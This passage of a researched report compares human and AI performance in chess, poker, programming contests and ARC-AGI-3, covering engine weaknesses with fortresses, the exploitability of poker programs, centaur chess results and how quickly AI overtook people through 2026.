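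Stockfish became able to solve Rudolph's study in 2023. Another TalkChess thread, *Stockfish 8.10. solves now classic position fast* (Jouni, 2023), showed a development build from October of that year choosing the bishop sacrifice. In the same thread, Stockfish 16, then the latest release, still chose to capture a pawn after searching 476 million positions in 79 seconds, and it evaluated White as 7.45 pawns behind.

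The Stockfish developers say version 18, from January 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. They partly credit a method that corrects the engine's estimates using patterns it finds during the search. Version 19 has since gained up to 44 rating points in the team's own tests, though a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean it evaluates fortresses better.

### Exploitability in poker

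A poker player can win for a long time through luck, and a program that beats one opponent may lose to another. Researchers therefore use a measure that depends on neither. The exploitability of a fixed strategy is the average amount per hand that a perfect opponent, who knew the strategy exactly, would win against it. Write u(τ, σ) for the average winnings of strategy τ against strategy σ when the players take turns in each seat. Then

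exploitability(σ) = max over all τ of u(τ, σ).

In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1 points a game, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of the games and loses 30 per cent.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two-player poker is zero-sum, which means that one player's winnings are the other's losses. If both players use the same equilibrium strategy, σ*, and take turns in each seat, each averages zero. If some strategy τ could win on average against σ*, a player would gain by switching to it, and σ* would not be an equilibrium strategy. So u(τ, σ*) is never above zero, and the exploitability of σ* is zero.

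A program that played the equilibrium strategy σ* could lose a hand or a whole evening, but it would not lose on average. If people keep beating a program with a fixed strategy by more than luck can explain, its strategy must differ from an equilibrium, and its exploitability must be at least as large as their average winnings per hand. This argument does not hold for games with three or more players.

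Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player game in which a player may bet any number of chips. The version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). The best programs of the time therefore solved a smaller game, in which their builders grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. When an opponent bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

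That rounding creates errors an opponent can exploit. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the program has strategies only for bets of 50 and 100. If the opponent bets 70, the program treats it as 50. Calling a bet of 50 means putting in 50 chips to compete for 200, which is profitable if the program wins more than 25 per cent of the time. Calling 70 means putting in 70 to compete for 240, which is profitable only above about 29 per cent. The program will therefore call with a hand that wins 27 per cent of the time and lose a little on average. It also starts the next round of betting with the wrong pot size.

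Lisý and Bowling measured how much programs of this type could lose. Their test player can look up what a program would do with each of the 1,326 possible two-card hands. After each of the program's actions, the test player updates the probability that the program holds each hand. It then chooses the bet that would win most if neither player bet again. This is well short of perfect play, so the program's exploitability is at least as large as the test player's winnings.

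The table gives those winnings in big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a player who folded every hand would lose an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the first two of the four betting rounds, the test player in these tests only checked or called.

| Program | Test player may bet only the pot or all its chips | Test player may choose among 56 bet sizes |
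|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Program that does not group hands | −0.5 | 2.4 |

Each of the four competition programs could lose more than three big blinds a hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Their competition results did not reveal this weakness. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in 2016, and less than 0.024 big blinds a hand separated the top three in their matches with each other. Act1 lost to Slumbot even though it was the less exploitable of the two in this test.

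The program in the last row isolates the effect of bet sizes because it distinguishes every hand. It planned only for bets equal to the pot or all of a player's chips. A perfect opponent limited to those bets would win just 0.09 big blinds a hand from it, but the test player won 2.4 a hand when other sizes were available. In the competition programs, grouping hands caused most of the losses, and unfamiliar bet sizes added less.

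Human opponents don't have this kind of access to a program's strategy. They see only its bets and some of its cards and have to work out the rest, so they would win far less than the test player did.

Professional poker players found weaknesses through play. In 2015 four of them finished ahead of Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon University program, although its makers considered the margin too small to rule out luck. In January 2017 four professionals lost clearly to its successor, Libratus. In the later betting rounds, Libratus calculated a new strategy for the exact amount its opponent had bet, so it no longer had to round that amount. Each night its makers also had a computer work out responses to bets the professionals had made that Libratus had not planned for, so an unusual bet size that worked one day might fail the next.

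A month before that match, Lisý and Bowling had written that programs would need to change their approach substantially to come close to an equilibrium. Libratus did change the approach. Its win shows that four experts could not find enough errors to beat it in the time they had, which is a weaker result than showing that it had low exploitability.

### Positions missing from training

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Such a program practises mostly on positions that its own games produce, and as it improves it steers away from moves it considers bad, so it sees even less of what follows them. Zahavy and colleagues tested whether this explained its trouble with their 53 positions. After ordinary training, AlphaZero judged fewer than 4 per cent of them correctly. The researchers then trained a version that started half its practice games from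 these and other puzzle positions, without giving it any solutions. It judged 96 per cent correctly. (They scored this experiment differently from the Stockfish comparison, so the two sets of percentages cannot be compared.)

In Penrose's original position, the ordinary AlphaZero's network predicted a win for White, and its search changed the prediction to a loss. The version trained on the puzzles correctly predicted a draw before and after searching.

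The new skill did not carry over far. When the researchers trained AlphaZero on a random 36 of the positions, it judged 15 of the remaining 17 correctly. When they instead held back Penrose's original position and all its variations, also 17 in total, and trained it on the rest, it judged only two of the 17 correctly. KataGo had the same difficulty with rings, as training it on one variant did little to help it with the next.

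Lack of practice would also explain AlphaGo's reply to move 78 and AlphaStar's response to MaNa's raids, but the evidence in each case is a single game. The poker programs fit this explanation less closely, because they had solved simplified games that left out some of the bets they later faced.

| Program | Human success | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol wins game four, March 2016 | A later version beats Ke Jie 3–0, May 2017 | 14 months |
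| Claudico | Four professionals finish ahead, 2015 | Libratus beats four professionals, January 2017 | Under two years |
| AlphaStar | MaNa wins a live game, January 2019 | A new version reaches Grandmaster, later in 2019 | Under a year |
| OpenAI Five | 29 teams win 42 games, April 2019 | A retrained version beats it in over 98% of games, June 2019 | Two months |
| Chess engines | Engines fail a fortress that people can solve, April 2017 | Stockfish finds the right move, October 2023 | Six and a half years |

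Only the chess row shows a repeat of the original test. In the other rows, a newer program did well against different opponents, and the old trick might still have worked on it. Chess engines also took the longest to overcome their weakness, probably because it rarely affected their results. Fortresses are rare in ordinary games, so an engine could gain hundreds of rating points without handling them correctly, whereas Libratus's opponents came back the next morning to try the same bets again.

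## What people add to chess engines: tournament records since 1998

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the first advanced chess match in León, Spain. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier. The engines seem to have cancelled out his advantage in calculation. But the match can't show whether either player did better with the engine than the engine would have done alone. The freestyle tournaments that followed are more useful for this, because human–engine teams and unaided engines played in the same events.

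### The 2005 upset

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the eight freestyle tournaments held on the Playchess server from 2005 to 2008. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier for the first. The favourites in the main event were two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, with 16 and 32 processors. Both went out before the quarter-finals, although the larger one had some human help. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Dieb Fritz, the only machine to get that far without human help, then lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer.

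In one of their games, Dieb Fritz's pawn push at move 17 left two of its pawns stuck on dark squares, where they blocked its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until that bishop was one of the few pieces left on the board, and won at move 47. The commentator, Dieter Steinwender, thought only a person could have planned so far ahead.

A team called ZackS won the tournament. It scored 6 points out of 7 in the qualifier and 6½ out of 8 in the main event, finishing a full point ahead of the field each time. Its members were Steven Cramton, a soccer coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire. Their American ratings of 1685 and 1381 were those of ordinary club players, but spectators had assumed that grandmasters were behind the team.

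Stephen and Cramton (2005) described their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*. They used three ordinary home computers, the best of which were a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 and a 64-bit AMD machine. They usually chose two or three candidate moves, from experience or because their engines agreed on them. Each man analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they checked it together in two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge.

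They had also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the decisive game of the final, against a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they used an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games. Their 16th move was a pawn advance he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. At move 23, nearly every engine's top choice was a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen to hinder Black's only sensible plan. They won that game and drew the other three.

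### Kasparov's claim about process

In a still-quoted passage of *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) concluded from this that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

Cramton and Stephen's scores in the earlier stages make it unlikely that they won by pure luck. They were "weak" only when playing without computers. They were experts in using engines, a different skill and the one the tournament tested. Their margin in the knockout rounds was thin. By their own account, they probably had a lost position in one quarter-final game, and a single win decided the final. Grandmasters with engines filled most of the quarter-final places.

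| Tournament | Winner |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | ZackS, two amateurs with three home computers |
| April 2006 | Zor-Champ, a team using Hydra |
| June 2006 | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka |
| October 2006 | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, Czech centaurs |
| March 2007 | Dagh Nielsen, Denmark |
| June 2007 | Vasik Rajlich again, with Iweta Rajlich |
| Late 2007 | Anson Williams, England |
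| 2008 | Eros Riccio, Italy |

The supercomputer that failed in 2005 powered the winning team ten months later. After that, the man who had written the leading engine won twice. So having the best engine or the best hardware mattered, as well as good process. Computers playing without human help were also catching up. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reported that one such computer, with 32 processors, came first among 112 entrants in a June 2007 qualifier. It finished sixth in the final.

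A long match outside these tournaments favoured the human side more clearly. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, won two games against Hydra and drew a third over many months. Hydra had just beaten Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½. Nickel's rating at ordinary chess never rose above 2128, well below master level. Correspondence players were already using engines routinely, so this counts as a centaur's win. Three games are not many, but they suggest that a person with days to think could add more to an engine's play than a person with an hour.

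### Regan's comparison of moves

Results depend on opponents and luck. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the moves instead. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, collected 4,374 performances, most of them one player's or engine's games in one event, and had a later engine, Stockfish 4, judge every move. He used three measures:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish 4's own choice
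- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the move was than Stockfish 4's choice
- the same error scaled to the position, because players make larger errors when one side is already ahead

He left out positions where either side was more than three pawns ahead.

The fairest comparison is between 850 freestyle performances and almost the same number by engines playing alone in the same years. If the two groups were equal, about half of the top performances would be freestyle. Freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 on matching moves, but slightly under half of the top places on the two error measures.

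A matching move has an error of zero, so a group that matches more often but has the same average error must lose more on the moves where it differs. Suppose a centaur and an engine both average 0.06 pawns of error per move, and the centaur matches on 60 per cent of moves and the engine on 55. The centaur's remaining moves lose an average of 0.15 pawns each, and the engine's about 0.13. Regan ranked the best performances and did not compare averages in this way, but his results would fit centaurs who usually chose well but occasionally made a larger mistake.

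Regan traces the engines' advantage on the error measures to matches run by CEGT, an engine-testing group, which gave engines two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus a few seconds per move.

Regan acknowledges several biases in his study. An earlier version used Rybka 3 as the judge, but many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves could have matched its choices. He switched to Stockfish 4 to avoid this. Some of his other comparisons include engines from the five years after the last freestyle tournament, which is unfair to the freestyle teams. The judge rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. He argues that it can still tell better play from worse, just as a net with large holes can still be used to compare how many particles are in two bodies of water.

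The matching measure is also hard to interpret because a team that consults two engines and plays the move they agree on will probably match a third engine more often, even if a simple script runs the engines and picks the move. Freestyle players did compare engines in this way. Regan's figures are good evidence that freestyle teams chose moves differently from single engines, but they can't show how much of the difference came from human judgement of chess.

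### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The best direct evidence comes from Nickel's 2014 tournament, in which 30 entrants all played each other. Before each round, they could choose whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play automatically. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports 96 games between a centaur and an unaided engine in the first 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, scoring 53½ to 42½.

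| Centaur's colour | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

Centaurs had White more often, which helps because White moves first. Weighting both colours equally lowers their score from 56 to about 54 per cent, a small lead of roughly 30 rating points. Evenly matched sides would produce a split of wins at least as lopsided as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

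The centaurs' lead also depended on the opponent. They played 30 of the games against Cryptic, a private engine running on powerful machines with 16 or 20 cores, and each side won four. Against all other engines, centaurs won 20 and lost nine. Better hardware apparently made up for Cryptic's lack of a human partner, though Cryptic may also have been a better engine.

Nickel thought the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in the opening. Automatic engines were predictable from game to game. According to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, Alcala, who finished second in the tournament, saw one of them lose in the French Defence in round 5 and prepared the same opening against it. Such preparation is a human contribution, but it would help less if the operator varied the engine's openings.

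Centaurs also lost time because a person had to read the analysis and enter moves by hand, while an unaided engine calculated throughout the game, including on its opponent's time. A centaur could also miss a win. In round 9 Erdogan Günes could have won with a queen check, but his engines rated the position as a draw and he exchanged queens. His opponent had seen the winning move on another engine, Komodo, while Günes was thinking. Juan Molina, who finished sixth, complained in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* that missed games and plain mistakes had a large effect on the standings.

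Engines had overtaken centaurs by 2017, when an engine playing alone won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. In an interview published during the tournament, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator would beat the best computers.

*“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) reports that freestyle players often contributed little chess judgement of their own and mainly decided which program to follow when programs disagreed. Engines of different types again give different advice, but now another program makes even that choice.

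### Jon Edwards and correspondence chess

People kept an advantage longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, databases and books, and requires only that players make the final decision themselves. Jon Edwards, an American who won its 32nd world championship in 2022, described his own methods and their decline in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023).

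His best example is a win against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. For White's 21st move in their position, a 2014 opening book listed only castling. Castling wins a pawn but leads to an ending in which each side has a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours. Black can then draw by setting up a blockade on the dark squares, which White's bishop can never attack. Engines of the time gave White credit for the extra pawn and preferred castling, an error much like the ones they made with fortresses.

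Edwards instead moved a rook to b5, written 21.Rb5, which offered to exchange it.

1. Black took the rook, and White recaptured with a pawn. No black pawn could now stop that pawn from advancing.
2. Each side then captured one more pawn, leaving five each.
3. The queens came off at moves 31 and 32. Each side still had a rook and a bishop, and White's rook could attack the dark squares that his bishop could not.
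4. Black's pieces had to guard against White's b-pawn. White's king meanwhile walked into Black's position and helped to capture the other pawns. White won at move 77.

Edwards had prepared the move before the game. He wrote that the engines could not search far enough ahead to find its value, but "a hard-working human" could. This is a clear case of a person finding a better move than the engines did, although we have only his account of what the engines preferred, and Black may have had better defences later.

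In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion Evgeny Lobanov with another prepared move. The move seems to lose a piece until a bishop sacrifice four moves later. He called it "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after that game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

He credits his world title, however, to "considerable fortune". He scored two wins and no losses in 16 games, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. 200 Open Games' *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a post by a correspondence master, reviews the final's 136 games, of which 119 were draws and 17 had a winner.

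- Most of the 17 were losses by a single player, Bock, who withdrew.
- In one game a player resigned a level position.
- Two more were one-move blunders. In one of them, František Michálek gave Edwards a knight for nothing.
- That leaves one game, Osipov against Schwetlick, that somebody won by outplaying an opponent.

Edwards finished ahead of Osipov on the tie-break, which gives more credit for beating players who scored well. Michálek had lost fewer games than Schwetlick.

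In that final, Edwards most wanted to beat Osipov. He planned to lure Black's b-pawn forward three squares, after which he believed his rooks would break through. Luring it forward one square took him 37 moves. Forcing the next advance would have taken so long that Black could have claimed a draw under the 50-move rule, so Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn. He thinks plans of this length are the main hope people have left against engines. His plan may well have been beyond any engine of the time, but it didn't win, and nobody has shown that an engine would have done worse with the position.

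### Draws in the world finals

Correspondence chess world championship finals used to have clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. The winner of the 24th, which began in 2009, had six wins and 10 draws (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). The winner of the 29th, which ended in 2018, had three wins and 13 draws (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*).

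Draws made up 75 per cent of games in the 25th final and 93.4 per cent in the 30th, according to figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. The 30th final ended in 2019, before Stockfish first used a neural network, so the draw rate had already risen a long way before the spread of neural-network engines in the early 2020s, which Edwards blames for the draws. The rate fell to 87.5 per cent in the 32nd final only because of Bock's withdrawal and a few blunders.

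A post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, lists 126 draws and no decisive games for the 33rd final, which ended in 2025. The count must be incomplete, because ten players share the title, and the whole field would have tied if every game had been drawn. If this final had 17 players, like the earlier ones, it had 136 games, so ten are missing from the count. Most likely, ten players each got a point from an opponent who dropped out, and nobody won a finished game.

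The same post reports 13 draws and no wins in the early results of the 34th final, which began in 2024. For the 2024 Candidates' Tournament, it reports 136 draws and one win, which followed a blunder outside an engine's top five choices. Another poster in the thread cited a decisive qualifying game as proof that engines could still improve. Someone replied that the loser had made a move that even a weak engine rejects at once. On this evidence, people most visibly affect modern correspondence games by making mistakes that lose them.

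A more recent final used Chess960, in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order, making opening databases much less useful. Iurii Koshmak won this final, the ICCF's Jubilee Chess960 World Cup, which ended on 9 June 2026, but only after an additional tie-break. Several players had lost games on time, and KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) says these forfeits significantly distorted the results.

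### The ceiling problem

These draws might mean that people no longer add anything, or that sound chess ends in a draw whoever plays it. In the second case, a centaur slightly better than an engine would have almost no chance to show it.

Suppose that an engine alone makes a losing mistake in 2 games out of 100, and that a centaur (a person working with the same engine) does so in 1. In 100 games between them, the centaur would win about two, lose one and draw 97. Even though the person halves the number of losing mistakes, all 16 games of an event would be drawn about 60 per cent of the time. Showing that the centaur's lead was not luck would take more than 2,000 games, which is more than anyone will ever play at correspondence speed.

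The correspondence master behind 200 Open Games is certain that people add next to nothing to chess engines. He accepts that an expert who uses an engine carefully, and does not overrule it at critical moments, might be very slightly stronger than the engine alone. But he thinks that he and Stockfish would have virtually no chance of beating a beginner who simply follows Stockfish. In one recent season he drew both his games with a much weaker player. This is good evidence that a stronger human partner no longer wins games from the normal starting position, but it is only weak evidence of who would handle a difficult position better.

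Few people have tried the direct test, a centaur against an unassisted engine at correspondence speed. In *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, a TalkChess thread from February 2021, Jef Kaan played White with several engines to consult, against an engine playing alone on a faster computer. He offered a draw after 16 moves. Kaan wrote that engines with neural networks had become almost impossible to steer into positions they misjudge. Another participant, Mike Babigian, thought it could still be done occasionally, but that finding such a line took enormous resources. He could use a hundred processor cores on a single opening and assumed many of his rivals could too.

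One game is too little evidence for a conclusion. A poster on Lichess proposed entering an ICCF tournament and playing whatever move Stockfish 17.1 chose after three minutes. He predicted that every game would be a draw, but he knew of nobody willing to make the effort to try it.

Even that experiment would run into the ceiling. Engine developers avoid it by starting test games from lopsided openings, chosen so that the side with the advantage wins about half the time. Each pair of opponents plays the opening twice, once from each side. If one wins with the better position and draws with the worse one, it has outplayed the other. A centaur and an engine could play the same way, with equal hardware and enough time for the person to think. A few hundred games might then reveal a difference that would not show up in thousands of ordinary games.

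## Programming contests and puzzle tests repeated as AI improved

Correspondence chess now produces so many draws that a small difference between a centaur and an engine would rarely show in the results. Programming contests separate entrants much better, and organisers repeat them under similar rules, so a later contest may retest a person's win over an AI. AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs such contests, let OpenAI systems compete against the finalists at its world finals in July 2025 and July 2026. In March 2026, leading AI models almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, but one had a perfect score by November.

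### Heuristic and algorithm contests

In an AtCoder heuristic contest, everyone works on one optimisation problem that nobody can solve exactly in the time available, such as planning the shortest route for a van with 500 stops. Entrants write a program that finds a good solution, submit it, look at the provisional score and try to improve it. Under the rules of the latest final (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026), entrants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, and AtCoder decided the final ranking by running each entrant's last program on new inputs. A program that did well only on the provisional inputs would have dropped in the ranking.

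An algorithm contest has several problems that demand exact answers. A program earns all the points for its problem if it is correct and none otherwise. Ties go to whoever reached the score sooner, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt, so wrong attempts don't affect the rank of an entrant who finishes with more points than anyone else.

### The 2025 heuristic final

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, scored 1,812,272,558,909 points and OpenAI's model scored 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). His lead of about 9.5 per cent is hard to interpret as a difference in skill, because each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula.

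Heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported that all entrants used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder. This can hardly have included the computers that ran the AI model, which heise describes as comparable to OpenAI's o3. The model worked without human help and led for most of the contest. It briefly lost the lead and regained it before Dębiak overtook it at the end, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The AI might well have won with a shorter time limit, but Dębiak had hardly slept during the three days of contests beforehand.

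OpenAI did not enter the 2025 algorithm final because its models weren't good enough, according to Understanding AI. The record therefore lists one human win that year, although people were ahead in both divisions.

### An AI win in December 2025

Five months later, on 14 December 2025, an AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, the four-hour AHC058, against 804 people. The winner was ALE-Agent, a programming agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI had been entering in these contests with AtCoder's permission. It had come 21st of about 1,000 in May, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

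The problem concerned machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Entrants had 500 steps in which to buy and upgrade machines. The main decision was which series of machines to invest in. Changing a single step rarely corrects a bad choice, because a different investment helps only if many other steps change as well.

The organisers expected entrants to solve it in two stages:

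1. Sketch many overall plans with a quick method, such as a greedy one, which takes whatever looks best at each step.
2. Refine the best plans by simulated annealing. This method tries random changes, keeps those that help, and sometimes accepts a harmful one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

ALE-Agent's program followed the same outline, but during the second stage it could also discard a large part of the plan and rebuild it greedily. While rebuilding, it valued machines that were not yet running as if they were already useful. The program by the runner-up, a person who competes as yosupo, also made large changes to its plan. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought ALE-Agent won because its program rebuilt the plan in varied ways.

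Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it, because a good greedy method requires insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he thought people had still done that part better, but the amount of trial and error impressed him. Sakana AI reports that the agent called two language models 4,773 times during the contest, or about 20 times a minute.

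ALE-Agent finished first once, but its rating across all its contests would rank it 66th among active entrants, so that win does not mean it is better than the best people. An agent that enters enough contests will probably win one before it is the favourite in any of them.

### The 2026 finals

The 2026 heuristic final took place over two days, with no submissions allowed overnight. The extra time should have helped people, since Dębiak had needed nearly all of the ten hours in 2025. The organisers also picked a problem designed to favour people. They offered the winner a bonus of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of 1,000,000 yen, for also beating the AI.

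Nobody collected the bonus. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed several more days, or longer, to catch up with the AI, but he told Understanding AI that any such estimate was very uncertain.

The algorithm final the next day lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored the maximum of 8,300. The best human contestant, tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

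No finalist solved C or E, so the runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. A person had therefore solved D, one of the two hardest problems, which took the AI about three hours and several failed attempts. But the AI solved C within an hour. Some finalists may have skipped C to work on D, which was worth more.

Speed at writing code explains little of this result. Dębiak described AtCoder's algorithm finals as heavy on thinking and relatively easy on programming. The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said it combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest. He said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

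### The school olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is another annual programming contest, held for secondary-school students. AI overtook these students and AtCoder's finalists within a few weeks of each other in 2026. It could have overtaken the students earlier, because even the IOI's winner is not necessarily among the best programmers in the world.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes the system that outscored the students. Its builders trained a language model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on selected programming problems. During the contest, the system wrote varied solutions, evaluated them and revised them. It had the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the contestants.

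| Date | Contest | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IOI | OpenAI system at the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal | About half of the contestants did better |
| May 2025 | AtCoder regular heuristic contest | ALE-Agent 21st | 20 people did better |
| July 2025 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI system second | Dębiak won by 9.5% |
| 2025 | IOI | OpenAI system sixth | Five of 330 contestants did better |
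| December 2025 | AHC058 | ALE-Agent first | Best person second |
| July 2026 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI system first | Perhaps days of work behind |
| July 2026 | AtCoder algorithm final | OpenAI system first, 8,300 points | Best person 4,300 |
| August 2026 | IOI | Nemotron system, 535.4 of 600 | Best contestant 498.27 |

The IOI results come from different developers, so they show how the best entered system changed, and don't follow one program as it improved.

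### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can work out how to play an unfamiliar game. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, launched it in March 2026. The program is given a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of the actions it may take, but not the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels.

The score depends on how many actions the program takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. ARC Prize squares the ratio, so a program that takes 40 actions on a level with a human baseline of 20 gets a quarter of the credit. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline.

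In March people could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.51 per cent. This comparison exaggerates an ordinary person's lead. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and each game was solved by at least some of them, but no one person had to solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the records of their play that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent. The scoring also gives very little credit to a program that solves a level slowly.

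Another part of the gap came from how ARC Prize ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

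ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from a standard setup and one from an adapted setup. The standard setup is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long sessions. In the table, the March and July scores are from Zeng and colleagues, the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores in the last three rows are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

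| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapted scores are the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking one move ago. Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning effort in the adapted setup, but between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent in the standard setup.

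GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that once the best models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected a gap in efficiency to remain even after programs learned to finish the games. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 published games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

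People were still much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra in September. Its best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. But cheaper systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a freely available model. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition.

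### How long the human leads lasted

A yearly contest can date the loss of a lead only to within a year. People led the AtCoder heuristic final in July 2025 and had lost that lead by July 2026, but an AI could have overtaken them at any point in between. ALE-Agent's December win doesn't narrow this down much, because the agent's rating was modest. For the algorithm final, Minaiev's remark suggests the change came in the first half of 2026.

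The date when AI matched people on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the setup and on which people are used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra matched the human baseline in September, less than six months after the benchmark's launch. But Zeng and colleagues had already reached 95 per cent on the published games in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, far above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. They had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. No model has yet reached 100 per cent with the standard setup.

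These intervals are too few to give a reliable rate, and the contests changed between rounds. In 2026, AtCoder set a new problem with a longer time limit, and OpenAI entered a different system. It is also unclear how many more days the finalists would have needed to catch up, or whether the AI would have improved further in the meantime. ALE-Agent had done best in short contests, but some of AtCoder's heuristic contests last two weeks.

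ARC-AGI-3 has a different problem as a measure of how long human leads last. Its designers looked for games that people could solve and AI could not, so people began with a large lead. They plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If AI models score badly on it at first, the choice of tasks will be part of the reason.

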